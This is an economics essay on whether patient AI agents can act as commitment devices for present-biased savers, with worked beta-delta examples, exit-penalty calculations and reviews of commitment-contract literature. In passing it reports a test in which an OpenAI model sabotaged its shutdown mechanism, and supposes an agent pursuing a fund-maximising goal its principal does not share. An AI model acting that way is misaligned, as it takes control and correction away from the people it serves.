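# AI agents as commitment devices for human patience: who gains when a patient agent acts for an impatient person

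## Present bias, commitment devices and AI agents

A commitment device is an arrangement a person makes now to limit or penalise their own later choices. People look for such devices because they often spend sooner than they planned to. For example, an employee may plan to start paying more into a pension next month, then keep postponing the change because other things look more pressing. *Defined Contribution Pensions* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2002) checked 195 usable survey responses from employees at a large American food company against the company's pension records. Out of every 100 respondents, 68 said they were saving too little, though the paper concedes that it is unclear what people mean by this. Of those 68, 24 planned to raise their contributions in the next few months, but only 3 of the 24 did so in the four months after the survey.

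An AI agent, meaning software that can plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision, could make the transfer for the employee on payday. Products close to this exist. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* describes Rivo, a San Francisco firm whose service watches a customer's cash flow, moves idle balances into Treasury bills and returns the money in time for the customer's payments. JPMorgan Chase is considering a similar tool. Meta's agent Muse, launched in September 2026, can read bank accounts, although the firm that supplies the connection does not describe it as moving money between banks. These services mostly earn more on cash that the customer was leaving alone anyway. The employee needs an agent that keeps money away from a person who would rather have it on payday, which is harder.

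### Why the plan fails

Economists describe patience with a discount factor, the weight a person gives to a reward one period later relative to the same reward now. A factor closer to 1 means a more patient person, and small differences compound over time. A pleasure thirty years away has about 74% of the weight of the same pleasure today for someone with a yearly factor of 0.99, but only about 21% for someone with a factor of 0.95. The factor applies to what people enjoy or suffer, and only indirectly to money.

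A low discount factor does not explain the employee's behavior. If the weight on the future shrinks by the same proportion every period, the trade between February and March looks the same in January as it does in February. Someone who discounts this way may save very little, but they never planned to save more.

The employee's trouble is present bias: extra weight on the present that makes a person abandon plans they made earlier. Economists usually write it as the β–δ model. Its form comes from a 1968 model of how one generation cares about the next, which Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, an article of 1997, applied to a single person at different dates:

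U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the person's enjoyment today, u₁ is their enjoyment next period, and so on. The ordinary discount factor is δ, and β, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, multiplies the value of every later period. When β is below 1, the person gives today extra weight relative to all later dates, but still weighs those later dates against each other by δ alone. When β is 1, today gets no extra weight.

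Suppose that setting money aside costs the employee 6 units of enjoyment in the month they do it and brings 10 units later on, and that β is 0.5 and δ is 1. Then the same choice comes out in two ways:

- Deciding now about next month: 0.5 × (10 − 6) = +2, so save.
- Deciding now about this month: (0.5 × 10) − 6 = −1, so spend.

In January the employee sincerely prefers to start saving in February, and in February prefers to start in March. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) illustrates the same reversal with exercise and a nap. *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Laibson, 2010) uses massages: a present-biased person tends to choose a fifteen-minute massage now over a twenty-minute one in an hour, but chooses the twenty-minute one when both are a week away.

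The employee has a reason to want a commitment device only if they correctly foresee their own later present bias. Economists call such a person sophisticated, and call someone who expects the bias to be gone by next month naive. Collins writes in *Commitment* that a device can make the bad choice worse, make the good choice better, or take the choice away. The website stickK makes the bad choice worse. Users name a goal and stake money that goes to a charity, or to a cause they dislike, if they fail. Collins used it while writing his doctorate, staking sums such as $500 payable to the National Rifle Association, and missed one deadline. With the employee's numbers, any penalty above 2 units, payable later, would be enough to make them choose saving in February.

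A default is milder than a commitment device. It is what happens if the person does nothing, and the person can easily change it, as when an employer enrols new staff in the pension unless they opt out. Because a default requires no self-knowledge, it helps naive people, who would never think to buy a commitment device. It does not stop an employee who has decided to spend.

Ericson and Laibson prefer the phrase "present-focused" because not everyone who takes money early is making a mistake. A person who thinks the pension fund may go bust has good reason to want cash now and would gain nothing from a commitment device. Ericson and Laibson also leave open which standard to use in judging choices over time. This matters for the term "gain from patience", the extra value from waiting or saving compared with what the person would have done alone. In the example the gain is 4 units (10 − 6),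 but that figure leaves out β, and the employee on payday would dispute it. Counting it as a gain means judging by the employee's preferences when they made the plan.

### The worry and the reply

The principal is the person an agent acts for. The agent can be a human manager, an institution or an AI system. The provider is the firm that builds or runs an AI agent and may profit from how it acts. Usage varies, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) treats the designer of an AI system as its principal. In the pension case, the employee is the principal, the software is the agent and the company behind it is the provider.

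The worry about AI systems with long horizons (a horizon is the date up to which a person or an agent counts consequences) is that they could accumulate more wealth than humans simply by waiting. Owners of capital who wait longer before spending tend to end up with more of it. This has been limited so far because, as savers accumulated machines, each further machine earned less and workers' wages rose. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argues that this limit will disappear once AI and robots can fully replace labour. Without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would then go to those who start richest, save most, invest for long-run growth and bind themselves and their heirs to do the same. Death has also limited how much patient people accumulate. Andolfatto and Redekop (1998) avoided an outcome in which only the most patient own anything by letting some people in their model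 die each period and leave their wealth to heirs of random patience. An AI system need not die or have spendthrift heirs, and current models already answer questions about money now against money later far more patiently than people do, according to *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026). Trammell himself writes about human owners, so extending his argument to AI systems requires the further assumption that they come to hold capital on their own account.

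The reply is that a patient AI can be a human's agent. If the employee lets such an agent decide how much to save, the employee's wealth grows at the agent's pace instead of falling behind. The idea is older than AI. Laibson quotes the economist Robert Strotz, who remarked in 1956 that the personal financial managers whom actors employ are "the logical conclusion of the desire to precommit one's future economic activity". Two of Trammell's points also support the reply. He expects that people with the same budget for investment advice will get equally good advice from AI, and he notes that it may be much easier to get AIs than humans to commit to a policy.

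The same essay gives reasons for caution. Some investments are open only to large investors, so two equally patient agents may earn different returns for a rich and a poor principal. About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth, and an agent can do little for someone with nothing to save. Another difficulty is that the principal can revoke the agent's authority. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses commitment devices for a different purpose, binding AI agents to agreements with one another, but it warns of a similar problem. If the device consists of altering an agent so that it takes a certain action, the user could shut the agent down. Likewise, an employee who can dismiss the agent on payday is not much better bound than before.

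### Three questions that people merge

The effect of delegation should be judged by comparing the employee's total wealth with and without the agent, since money that flows into a pension is no gain if a credit card balance rises by the same amount. Experiments on delegation in other settings are somewhat encouraging. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews several in which handing a decision to a pre-set agent worked as a commitment, because participants could not change course during the game. In one, people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent than in person. The same review mentions work in which delegation made people more selfish and more inclined to cheat.

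An agent may also inherit the impatience it was meant to correct. Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025) quotes the abstract of a study in which people wrote instructions for AI buyers and sellers who then haggled for them. The results varied with the instruction writer's personality. Haggling over a price is quite different from saving for a pension, but an impatient person may well write impatient instructions. The β–δ model suggests that instructions the employee writes in January for February reflect the patient plan, while those written on payday for payday reflect the urge to spend. If so, when an instruction is written, and how easily a later one can override it, may matter more than the agent's own patience.

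Nothing in the model implies that delegation changes the person's own patience. The employee whose agent saves every month still has a β of 0.5, and the gain lasts only as long as the agent stays in place. Ericson and Laibson list among their open questions how far anyone's time preference can be altered. Delegation might also make the person less patient. Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is Your Agent*, argues that every delegation strengthens some human capacities and weakens others, and he contrasts an agent that removes friction from impulsive decisions with one that slows a person down long enough to reflect. His argument is about design and has no measurements behind it, but it fits an older concern of Laibson's, that financial innovation can leave people worse off by making their savings too easy to reach. A cash-sweeping service raises the return on idle money, but if it also lets the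 customer draw on investments that used to take effort to sell, it removes a commitment device that the customer may not have known they had.

For the employee in the earlier example, waiting is worth 4 units. In January, with β at 0.5, the employee values that gain at only 2 units, so a sophisticated employee would pay a provider up to 2 units immediately for an agent that forces the saving through. If the provider instead takes its fee out of the fund at the end, the employee discounts the fee by half as well and will agree to pay up to 4 units, which is the whole gain. At a fee of 4 units, delegation gets the money saved but leaves the employee no better off. This is capture, in which the gain from patience goes to the agent or its provider instead of the principal.

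Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI could soon get you more interest on your money* calls the interest that people lose by leaving cash where it is a "laziness tax". It cites a Reuters estimate that moving $3.8 trillion of American savings deposits into accounts paying 4% would cost banks another $79 billion a year. Banks now keep that money, and an agent that moved the deposits would send it to depositors, less whatever the agent's provider took. A Korean scheme that lets approved firms automatically ask banks for lower loan rates saved about 162,000 borrowers a combined 100.3 billion won in interest between February and July, so the gains from delegation can reach the people who delegate, at least when the task is as simple as asking for a lower rate.

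Either the provider or the AI system could capture the gain. A provider can do so by charging high fees, steering customers towards products that pay it, or keeping part of the interest, and a customer or regulator can look for all of these in the contract and the accounts. An AI system could do so even if the provider is honest. If training left it with a goal that the employee does not share, such as making the fund as large as possible, it might go on saving past the date on which the employee meant to spend. No contract over fees would prevent that. Hadfield and Koh compare the difficulty to incomplete contracts because designers cannot write down everything they want, so although AI agents are built to optimise, nobody can be sure what they are optimising. They also mention a test in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a mechanism for turning it off. The test did not involve savings, but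 an agent that resists being switched off would be a poor choice to manage them. The two risks can overlap, because market forces shape how firms design their agents.

Most of the evidence on these questions predates AI agents. Economic theory can predict what a patient agent would do for a present-biased principal, and when a later self will undo the arrangement. The law of trusts and foundations deals with agents that outlive the people they serve. Field experiments compare savers who had commitment accounts or automatic saving with savers who did not, although banks and employers provided the help. Records of robo-advisers, which invest customers' money automatically, provide evidence on what providers charge and what customers keep. Laboratory tests examine AI models directly, but on choices far smaller than a working life of saving. The longest run of cases comes from corporate history,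 in which managers kept profits inside the firm while shareholders wanted them paid out. Statistical work on evaluation addresses a problem with all long delegations: the principal may need many years of results to tell a good agent from a bad one.

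## Theory: a patient agent for an impatient person

Strotz (1956) analyzed the employee's problem in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He asked whether a person who has chosen the best possible spending plan will still follow it later if nothing unexpected happens, and concluded that they usually won't. The answer depends on how the person weights future pleasures. A man may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, in which case the weight he gives it stays the same whenever he thinks about it. But if the weight depends on how far away the day is, it grows as September approaches, and the old plan can stop looking best. Strotz proved that, with weights of this second kind, people keep to their plans if the weight shrinks at a constant rate for later dates, and in no other case.

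Strotz called naive people spendthrifts. Sophisticated people can either adopt a commitment device, which he called precommitment, or choose the best plan that they will actually follow. Strotz himself took his university salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner.

In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1978) described smokers and dieters as behaving like two people in a contest, one of whom wants clean lungs and the other tobacco. The one who wants tobacco needs only occasional control to spoil the other's plans. Some of the remedies Schelling collected are forms of delegation. People let a trustworthy friend control their cigarettes, and one company dining room took lunch orders at about 9:30, soon after breakfast, and then served only what people had ordered.

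Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, complained that economists since Strotz had avoided the central problem, self-control itself. They modelled a person as an organisation, with a planner who cares about the whole lifetime and a series of doers who each care only about their own moment, and compared the conflict to that between a firm's owners and its managers. Laibson (1997) combined present bias with an asset that its owner can sell only by giving one period's notice. Economists now commonly speak of one person's "selves" at different dates as shorthand for changing preferences.

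### One unit of wealth over three periods

A small example shows what an agent could add. A person has wealth of 1 to spend over three periods. Savings earn no interest, δ is 1 and β is 0.5. Spending c in a period brings enjoyment of ln c, the natural logarithm of c, so each further increase in spending adds less enjoyment than the one before.

Suppose the person makes a plan before the first period begins. All three periods lie in the future, so β reduces them equally and does not affect the plan. The person maximises ln c₁ + ln c₂ + ln c₃, and the best plan is to spend 1/3 in each period.

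When the first period arrives, the person maximises ln c₁ + 0.5 ln c₂ + 0.5 ln c₃ instead. With logarithmic enjoyment, the best shares are proportional to the weights, so the person spends 1/2 and plans to spend 1/4 in each of the other periods. In the second period the weights are 1 and 0.5, so the person spends two thirds of the remaining 1/2, which is 1/3, and has 1/6 left for the third period.

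Foresight does not help here. A sophisticated person knows that the second-period self will take two thirds of whatever remains, but that share is the same however much remains, so spending 1/2 at the start is still the best choice. Strotz's spendthrift and his careful planner therefore spend the same amounts in each period. This follows from logarithmic enjoyment and does not hold for every decision. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) describes a chore that takes more effort each day it is put off. Suppose it takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday, and effort feels twice as heavy on the day itself. A naive person waits on Thursday, since 1.5 looks better than 2, waits again on Friday, since 2.25 looks better than 3, and ends up doing the chore on Saturday. A sophisticated person foresees Friday's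 delay, compares 2 now with 2.25 on Saturday, and does the chore on Thursday. For a chore like this, an agent would only need to warn the person about Friday's delay.

In the spending example, a warning changes nothing, so the agent has to control the money to make a difference. If it obeys the current self, it pays out 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, as if the person had no agent, and its own patience has no effect. If it holds to the advance plan, it pays out 1/3 each time.

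To put a price on the difference, find the share of wealth x that the person would give up in advance to be sure of the plan. After paying, they have 1 − x and spend a third of it in each period. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the amounts, so the person is indifferent when

((1 − x)/3)³ = 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/36.

This gives (1 − x)³ = 27/36 = 0.75, so x = 1 − 0.75^(1/3), or about 9.1% of wealth. The last column of the table gives the amount that, if spent evenly, the planning self would value just as highly.

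| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Worth to the planning self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent holds to the advance plan, no fee | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| What the first-period self would like | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.945 |
| Agent obeys the current self, no fee | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.909 |
| Agent holds to the plan, fee of 9.1% | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.909 |

The principal and agent have that 9.1% to divide. A provider that charges 3% takes about a third of it, and one that charges 9.1% takes all of it, even though the person's spending is perfectly smooth and their account looks well run. Yearly fees can reach this level unnoticed, since a charge of 0.5% a year removes about 9% of an untouched balance in nineteen years. Savers gave up money in this way before software, when Christmas accounts, used to save for the holiday during the year, sometimes paid less interest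 than ordinary savings accounts. Schelling explains in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* that people accepted the lower rate because the bank kept them from spending the money, which they could not otherwise stop themselves from doing.

The gain depends heavily on β. With β at 0.7, which Laibson regards as typical of estimates, the same calculation gives about 2.5% of wealth instead of 9.1%, so a fee that seemed modest before would exceed the whole gain.

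Instead of an agent, the person could use Laibson's asset with its one-period notice. Suppose they put 2/3 of their wealth into it in advance and cannot borrow. In the first period they can reach only 1/3, which they spend. They also choose how much to release for the second period. At that point they weight the second and third periods equally, so they agree with the planner and release 1/3. The last 1/3 stays out of reach in the second period. This achieves the advance plan without a fee, but it fails if the person can borrow against the asset. Maxted (2023) studied present bias in models with uncertain income and costly borrowing, and found that it can do people a lot of harm, which illiquid assets do little to prevent. An agent that controls the savings account but not the credit card would probably do little better.

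### Needs that nobody else can see

The person in the example knows in advance what spending will be worth in each period. But a real person may unexpectedly face a broken boiler or a sick parent, and an agent that holds rigidly to 1/3 will then do harm. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies which commitment is best when needs are uncertain and only the person can observe them.

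The model has two dates. At the first, the person learns θ, a number for how much spending matters just then, and divides their money between spending c and saving k. The planning self values the outcome at θU(c) + W(k), where U and W are the enjoyment from spending now and later. The self who does the spending values it at θU(c) + βW(k). Both selves use the same θ and differ only in the weight β that the spending self puts on later enjoyment.

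Suppose again that wealth is 1, enjoyment is logarithmic and β is 0.5. The planning self wants to spend θ/(1 + θ), and the spending self wants to spend θ/(θ + 0.5). With an ordinary need, θ = 1, the planning self wants to spend 1/2 and the spending self 2/3. But the planning self would also want to spend 2/3 in an emergency that doubled the need to θ = 2. An agent that receives a request for 2/3 therefore cannot tell whether the person is tempted or has an emergency.

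The agent can still rule out some requests. If needs never rise above 1.8, the planning self would never want to spend more than 1.8/2.8, or about 64%, so any larger request must come partly from temptation. This is the intuition behind the paper's main result, that the best arrangement is often a minimum-savings rule, under which the person must save at least a fixed amount and may do as they like with the rest.

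The model also determines how high the minimum saving rate should be. Suppose θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.2 and 1.8. The limit on spending should be right for the average need among the people it stops. Here it stops everyone with a need above 0.6, and their average need is 1.2. The planning self would spend 1.2/2.2, or about 55%, at that need, so the rule is to save at least 45%. This leaves the person entirely free a quarter of the time. Weaker temptation calls for a lower minimum and allows more freedom. With β at 0.7, the minimum falls to 42% and the person is free almost half the time.

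A minimum-savings rule is the best arrangement only if larger needs do not become rarer too abruptly; otherwise more complicated rules do better. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, also corrected two of the original paper's other propositions. They showed that the best contract may include money-burning, an option that gives the person more now but destroys some of their wealth. An early-withdrawal penalty is an example if nobody receives the money.

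Amador and colleagues note that if an outsider could verify needs, the contract could specify them, and the conflict between commitment and flexibility would disappear. The paper sets this case aside, but the remark is its most useful one for AI agents. A locked savings account can't verify needs, but software that reads a person's bills, bank statements and messages can verify some of them, such as those shown by a redundancy notice or a hospital invoice. It could release money for those and refuse it for a whim. Any gain from this would come from the agent's information, not its patience, and its size is unknown. Many needs leave no document, and a person who controls what the agent sees can mislead it. The access also creates a risk for the customer, because the provider learns more about when they are weak.

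### Why few people buy a commitment

If commitment is worth 9% of wealth, demand for it should be high. Strotz already asked why precommitment was not more common, and he blamed uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities, which makes people willing to pay for options instead. *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (Laibson, 2015) examined the question quantitatively. It considered only "pure" commitments, those that restrict choice and bring no tax break or other benefit. Markets offer few of these, and in most experiments only a minority of people accept one.

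His example is a task that takes about an hour, such as joining a pension scheme in which the employer matches contributions. An hour of the person's time is worth $20 on average, but it varies between $0 and $40 from day to day. Each day of delay costs $5, and β is 0.7. Beforehand, the person can commit to doing the task on the first day or leave the date open. They prefer to leave it open even if commitment is free, because the benefit of waiting for a day when their time is worth less outweighs the cost of their procrastination. With other numbers they sometimes prefer to commit, typically when the value of their time varies less. But if commitment costs $5, including the trouble of setting it up, nearly all of these cases disappear.

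Overconfidence about future patience weakens demand further. Laibson considers a person whose β is 0.7 but who expects it to be 0.85 in future. In the three-period example, someone with a β of 0.5 who expects 0.75 would pay at most 1.6% of their wealth for a commitment worth 9.1% to them. This limits what a provider can openly charge, but it also means the people who would gain most may never sign up.

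Laibson's calculations suggest that people may adopt commitments that are free or nearly free, and an AI agent could make one almost effortless to set up. It could also reduce the loss of flexibility if it could verify a person's needs. Neither change would make people less overconfident.

However, people may accept restraint without asking for it. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, observes that employers and universities impose deadlines, attendance rules and progress reports on people who would never have bought them separately. Universities also block classroom wifi without advertising it. He argues that people choose an institution by how well its earlier members did, without working out why, so institutions that quietly restrain their members do well and attract more. Customers might choose a savings agent in the same way, by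 its past customers' balances. This would restrain people who do not know they need it, provided the published balances are accurate and net of fees. The same lecture shows that when people rely on forecasts of their own behavior instead, employers can exploit naive workers, who agree to terms expecting to make efforts they will not make.

### Which self is the principal

So far the planning self has been the principal, since the 9.1% gain is measured by that self's preferences. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, gave reasons to hesitate about this choice. He argued that people normally defer to their later preferences, so a traveller who expects to want a film in the evening books a hotel room with a television. The troubling case is the traveller who expects to want the film and for that reason asks for a room without a television. Schelling found no "superself"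 who could judge fairly between the changing preferences, only selves that take turns in command, some of whom care strongly about what happens during another's turn.

An agent then has to take sides, and people usually know which side they would take. When a drunk friend asks for the car keys, they feel bound to the sober friend who made them promise to refuse. Schelling finds the choice harder in other cases. Some attempts to give up smoking are so certain to fail, he thinks, that surrender is kinder, and people who bind themselves to an exercise programme may get bored and regret it. He adds that he writes about these questions only when he is awake, so the self who would rather stay in bed "goes unrepresented".

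In an MIT working paper of August 2026, Schrage applies Schelling's argument directly to AI agents. Traditional principal–agent theory deals with disloyal agents, but Schrage worries that a perfectly loyal agent can serve the wrong principal, because the principal is several selves and the agent sides by default with whichever of them wrote the latest prompt. His example is a chief financial officer who goes through seventeen of an agent's recommendations after midnight and approves nearly all of them. The officer undoubtedly approved them, but the exhausted self who wanted an empty queue may have overruled the self who set the quarter's priorities.

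His remedy starts with a charter, a standing instruction that the person writes in a calm moment. It sets out what the agent may do, when it must stop and ask, and who may override it. In the sample charter for the financial officer, the agent may not automatically put the latest instruction above earlier commitments. When the two conflict, it must show the officer the earlier commitment and what would be lost by departing from it, and ask what has changed: an assumption, the measure of success, a constraint or a trade-off.

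The charter works alongside a log, which Schrage calls a commitment ledger. Suppose the officer has told the agent to flag any supplier contract that renews at more than 5% above the old price, and at 11 p.m. orders it to push one through. The agent records the conflict and submits it for a decision, rather than obeying or refusing. Over time, comparing the person's commitments with what happened would show how often one self overrides another.

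The third device is "Reflective Escrow", in which the agent finishes the work but holds back the result until the person submits a revised instruction that changes one of the same four things. Rewording the old instruction does not count. Schrage would reserve this for important decisions and let routine actions proceed without delay.

This is a conceptual paper without data. It uses the vocabulary of game theory but leaves the mathematics for later. Its central prediction is that people who use agents to avoid deliberation will diverge over the next decade from people who use them to examine it, but this has not been tested. Schrage concedes that many people will not want to be measured in this way, and that constant reflection would crowd out much of what is good about acting without it. He also warns that an agent that holds someone to their past wishes stops them from changing as a person,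 so his charter has to allow deliberate changes of mind.

The three-period example shows a weakness in the scheme. Suppose the first-period self asks for 1/2, and the agent asks what has changed. The person might truthfully say that the boiler has broken, but a tempted person could say the same. If the agent cannot check, then in the model of Amador and colleagues any explanation that releases the money for one person will release it for everyone who wants it. Schrage recognizes the problem, writing that "a revision that costs nothing to fake was never a commitment at all", but a plausible revision is easy to compose, especially with an AI's help. The escrow would be a much stronger commitment if it also released the money only one period after the request, as Laibson's asset does.

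Schrage's scheme favours the planning self in practice, because people tend to write charters in calm moments, far from temptation, when the planning self is in charge. The obvious objection is that this is paternalism. The first-period self in the example is an adult who understands the choice and wants to spend 1/2. That self prefers no commitment to the equal plan, and would give up about 3% of the wealth to escape the plan. The planning self had no spending of its own, so it gave up nothing by being patient.

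The best reply is that the person never quite abandons the planning self's view. Economists commonly leave β out when they judge welfare, and Laibson points out that the person agrees with them about every choice that lies wholly in the future. Even the first-period self, who wants to spend 1/2 today, wants to divide the rest equally between the second and third periods. Each self disagrees with the plan only about how much to spend in its own period. Obeying the latest instruction would also favour one self over the others, namely the one who is spending at the time. This reply is enough to defend an agent that holds people to plans they made themselves, but not a provider that enrols people in restraint they never asked for and cannot easily leave.

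It also does not settle how far a person's authority over their later selves should go. Strotz thought the question basically unanswered, if not unanswerable, because one individual over time is really many individuals and "consumer sovereignty" does not determine which of them is sovereign. As a practical compromise, he suggested that Mr Smith is as good a judge as anybody of how the Mr Smith of 1960 should fare against the Mr Smith of 1970, so he may bind himself as long as the binding starts a couple of years ahead. Strotz distrusted decisions that bring pleasure now and burdens later. An agent could follow a similar rule by carrying out new instructions about later periods and delaying any that would raise spending today. In the example, this rule produces the equal plan and lets someone who has really changed their mind have their way after one period. However, someone whose boiler has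 in fact broken must also wait unless the agent can confirm it.

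## Theory: commitments that can be revoked or renegotiated

In the three-period example, an agent that holds a person to the advance plan is worth 9.1% of their wealth, provided the person leaves it in charge. In practice, the person can usually dismiss the agent or give it a new instruction when the plan starts to bind. The agent therefore helps only if doing so is costly, slow or difficult.

### How large an exit penalty has to be

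The advance plan spends 1/3 in each period. If the first-period self dismisses the agent, they spend 1/2 at once, and the later selves, now without help, spend 1/3 and 1/6. Suppose dismissal costs a share x of the person's wealth, so that all spending shrinks by the factor 1 − x. With β at 0.5, the first-period self is indifferent between staying and leaving when

2 ln(1 − x) + ln(1/2) + 0.5 ln(1/3) + 0.5 ln(1/6) = 2 ln(1/3).

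This gives (1 − x)⁴ = 8/9, so x is about 2.9%.

The person could also keep the agent but order it to pay out 1/2 now and limit each later self to 1/4. The last two spending terms then become 0.5 ln(1/4) each, the condition becomes (1 − x)² = 8/9, and x rises to about 5.7%.

| What the person does in period 1 | Spending in periods 1, 2 and 3 | Penalty needed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the plan | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | none |
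| Dismisses the agent | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 2.9% of wealth |
| Orders the agent to pay more now and bind the later selves | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 5.7% of wealth |

A person who dismisses the agent gets 1/2 today but leaves the rest to a second-period self who will take two thirds of it. If the agent accepts new orders, the person can override it and get the same 1/2 today while the agent still protects the rest. Overriding is therefore more tempting than dismissal, and the penalty needed to protect the original plan is about twice as large. If the agent resigned whenever the person overrode it, the smaller penalty would be enough, but that threat is hard to believe from a provider that earns fees for as long as the customer stays.

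These figures are for a sophisticated person. A naive one expects to divide the remaining money evenly without help, so dismissing the agent looks as good as giving it new orders, and deterring either takes the 5.7% penalty. In the second period the person is tempted again, this time to spend 4/9 of the original sum instead of 1/3. Preventing that takes a penalty of 3.7% of the original wealth, or 5.5% of the money then left. With β at 0.7, the first-period penalties for a sophisticated person fall to about 0.6% for dismissing the agent and 1.5% for giving it new orders.

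If needs never varied, nobody would pay the penalty. But if a broken boiler doubled the value of spending in the first period, the person would be willing to give up as much as a fifth of their wealth to escape the plan, so they would pay the 5.7% penalty. A provider that collects such penalties profits from its customers' emergencies and lapses.

The provider also has a reason to settle privately. Suppose the contract sets a penalty of 10% and escaping is worth 5.7% to the tempted person. The person would stay rather than pay the penalty, and the provider would collect nothing. If the person instead offers the provider 4% to ignore the clause, both gain at the expense of the planning self, who can no longer object. This is renegotiation, in which principal and agent agree to change the original instruction. A penalty payable to a charity, as on stickK, removes the provider's reason to settle,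 though the provider must also be unable to waive it as a favour to a good customer.

### Long contracts and the right to leave

Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, studied a subtler way for firms to hold customers who underestimate their own present bias. The firm offers two options at each date. The "baseline" gives little now and a great deal later, while the "alternative" gives more now and less later. Customers sign because they expect to choose the baseline, and then choose the alternative every time. They found that the welfare loss from present bias still shrinks towards zero as the contract gets longer, so a long contract can serve these customers well.

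Their illustration has three periods, wealth of 1, β of 0.5 and δ of 1, with enjoyment equal to the square root of spending. The contract without options that best suits the customer at signing pays 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. A firm can profit by instead paying 8/27 at once and then offering two options. One pays nothing in the second period and 50/27 in the third, and the other pays 8/27 in the second and 7/81 in the third. The customer expects to wait for the 50/27, nearly twice their whole wealth, so at signing this offer looks as good as the contract without options. In the second period, they take the 8/27. The firm pays out 0.68 in total and keeps 0.32. To the planning self, the customer's spending is worth only as much as about 64% of their wealth spread evenly, against 84% if they had saved alone.

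Competition between firms returns that profit to the customer, who then spends 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. Gottlieb and Zhang prove that the same pattern holds for any number of periods. The customer spends as someone without present bias would, except that the last period gets the reduced weight β. At each date the customer puts the sacrifice off by one period, and it finally lands on the last one, where they can put it off no further. The last period matters a lot when there are three and very little when there are thirty. With the same square-root enjoyment, the share of wealth lost compared with equal spending is:

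| | 3 periods | 30 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Long contract from competing firms | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Naive person saving alone | 15.6% | 33% |

The contract needs a decoy, a large reward for waiting that the firm expects never to pay. In the competitive three-period case the reward has to be 25/9, almost three times the customer's wealth. Citanna, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023), in a *Corrigendum*, pointed out that if there is a ceiling on how much enjoyment money can bring, no reward may be large enough, and the market then has no equilibrium. Where an equilibrium exists, the main result stands. The figures in the table are unaffected because they use square-root enjoyment, which has no ceiling. Still, it is hard to imagine a regulator allowing a savings product built on such a decoy.

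The result still holds when customers can leave. In life insurance, for example, customers may cancel but insurers may not drop them. The insurer takes in more than it pays out in the early years and repays the difference later, so a customer who leaves forfeits what they have overpaid. Customers who expect to choose the baseline have even more to look forward to, so they have even less reason to leave. When contracts are short, the right to leave can help, because firms won't lend to people who can walk away, which stops tempted customers from borrowing too much. Gottlieb and Zhang show that the right to leave cannot help when contracts are long enough.

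However, this right to leave is weaker than the right to dismiss a savings agent. The insurance customer who cancels leaves the overpayment behind, while a saver who closes an account normally takes the balance with them, so the agent can no longer hold them to the plan. Gottlieb and Zhang note that a naive customer may keep intending to leave and never do it if the cost of leaving is immediate, but may expect to stay and then leave if the cost comes later. An exit fee meant as a commitment should therefore be due on the day of exit.

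If one firm sets the terms, a long contract still spreads spending efficiently over time, but the firm captures more than the gain from patience. The customer ends up worse off than if they had refused the contract, and the firm earns more than it would from a customer without present bias.

For the loss to vanish, the firm must also know β, though it need not know how naive the customer is, since the contract is the same for every degree of naivety. If the firm didn't know β, a more patient customer could sign the contract designed for a more biased one, stick to the baseline and collect the decoy payment, and the firm would lose money. To prevent this, firms give the more biased customers contracts with too much spending at the start, which causes a loss that does not vanish however long the contract lasts. An AI provider that reads years of a customer's transactions could probably estimate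 β much better than an insurer can. That would make better contracts possible, but it would also let a provider without competitors work out how much it could take from the customer.

The result also fails when contracts are not exclusive. A customer who can sign with a second firm will pick whichever option pays most in total and borrow elsewhere to smooth their spending. Firms can then no longer offer decoys, and the customer does no better than someone saving alone, who in the table loses a third of their wealth over thirty periods. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in the *Supplement to "Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents"*, add that a high enough cost of contracting with another firm would restore the commitment. AI agents are likely to lower that cost, since they can find a loan in seconds, just as they can open a savings plan.

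Customers who know their bias do not share in the gain. They are not fooled by the decoy, so they ask for a contract without options. That contract suits the self who signs it and locks in heavy spending on the first day. In this model, people are better off not learning about their bias, but only if they sign when there is already money to spend. A sophisticated person who signs before the first spending date would choose the advance plan, as the person in the three-period example does.

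Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, question whether contracts of this kind are evidence of present bias. Their customer has consistent preferences but a discount factor that varies at random from period to period, and only the customer sees it. If the factor is 0.4 three quarters of the time and 0.9 otherwise, a customer offered 50 units of enjoyment now or 100 a period later usually takes the 50. Offered the same choice for a later date, the customer always chooses the 100, because the factor they expect to have then averages 0.525. These choices look present-biased, although the customer never abandons a plan.

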